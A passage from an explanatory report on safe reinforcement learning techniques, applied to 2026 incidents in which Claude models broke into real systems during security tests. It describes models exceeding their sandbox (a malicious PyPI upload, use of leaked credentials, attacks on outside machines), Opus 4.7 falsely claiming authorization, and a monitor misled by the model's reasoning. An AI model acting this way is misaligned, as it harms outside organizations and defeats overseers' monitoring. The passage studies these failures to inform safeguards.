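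Google had used a similar idea in its own data centers. DeepMind (2018) wrote that one of its agent's eight safety mechanisms there was to estimate its confidence in every potential action and eliminate those with low confidence. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that DeepThermal, an offline reinforcement learning system, controls combustion in four large coal-fired power plants in China.

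There is little evidence of lasting use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work in commercial buildings as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. There seems to be no comparable published account of a deployed language-model agent that ranks its actions by a lower confidence bound or picks them with a quantilizer. Published safeguards for deployed language-model agents rely more on sandboxes, human approval and separate classifiers that block dangerous actions.

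### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

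Anthropic later replayed the run up to a point before the upload and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. In one exchange, the model answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to at most 1 or 2%.

Even these low figures could justify stopping. Suppose retrieving the flag earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100. At 5%, the attack scores 1 − 5 = −4 points on average, before any penalty for uncertainty. At 1%, the average is zero, and subtracting one standard deviation would lower the score by another 10 points. But this reasoning applies only if the score includes harm to outsiders, and the exercise's stated objective was to retrieve the flag.

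A penalty would also have needed a better estimate than the one in the model's written reasoning. That reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. The information was available, but the context of the task had biased how the model read it.

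An uncertainty estimate from fresh copies would therefore have produced a much larger penalty. Copies that read the whole transcript might have inherited the transcript's bias. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic didn't test an uncertainty penalty, so these comparisons show only that a useful signal existed.

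Doubt by itself didn't change what Mythos 5 did. At the point where it committed to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to about 88% with added evidence of a real target. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. A penalty would have had to change the choice directly instead of relying on the model to act on its doubts. An explicit line saying that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

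Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, resembled the agent that confidently deletes the wrong folder. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers asked at various points whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it had no authorization. A penalty based on its first answer would have been small in most cases, but requiring it to name the source of its permission would have exposed the error.

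Quantilizing would have helped little if the reference policy had been the model itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs in separate tests, for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. At that rate, a quantilizer that ranks whole runs and keeps the top fifth could take such actions every time without breaking its guarantee.

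The incidents also show the value of a safe fallback. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but its command to quit failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into another organization's machine. An internal research model attacked outside systems after its target had shut down. In every replay of that run where Anthropic provided a working way to end the task without penalty, the model stopped within four turns of discovering the shutdown.
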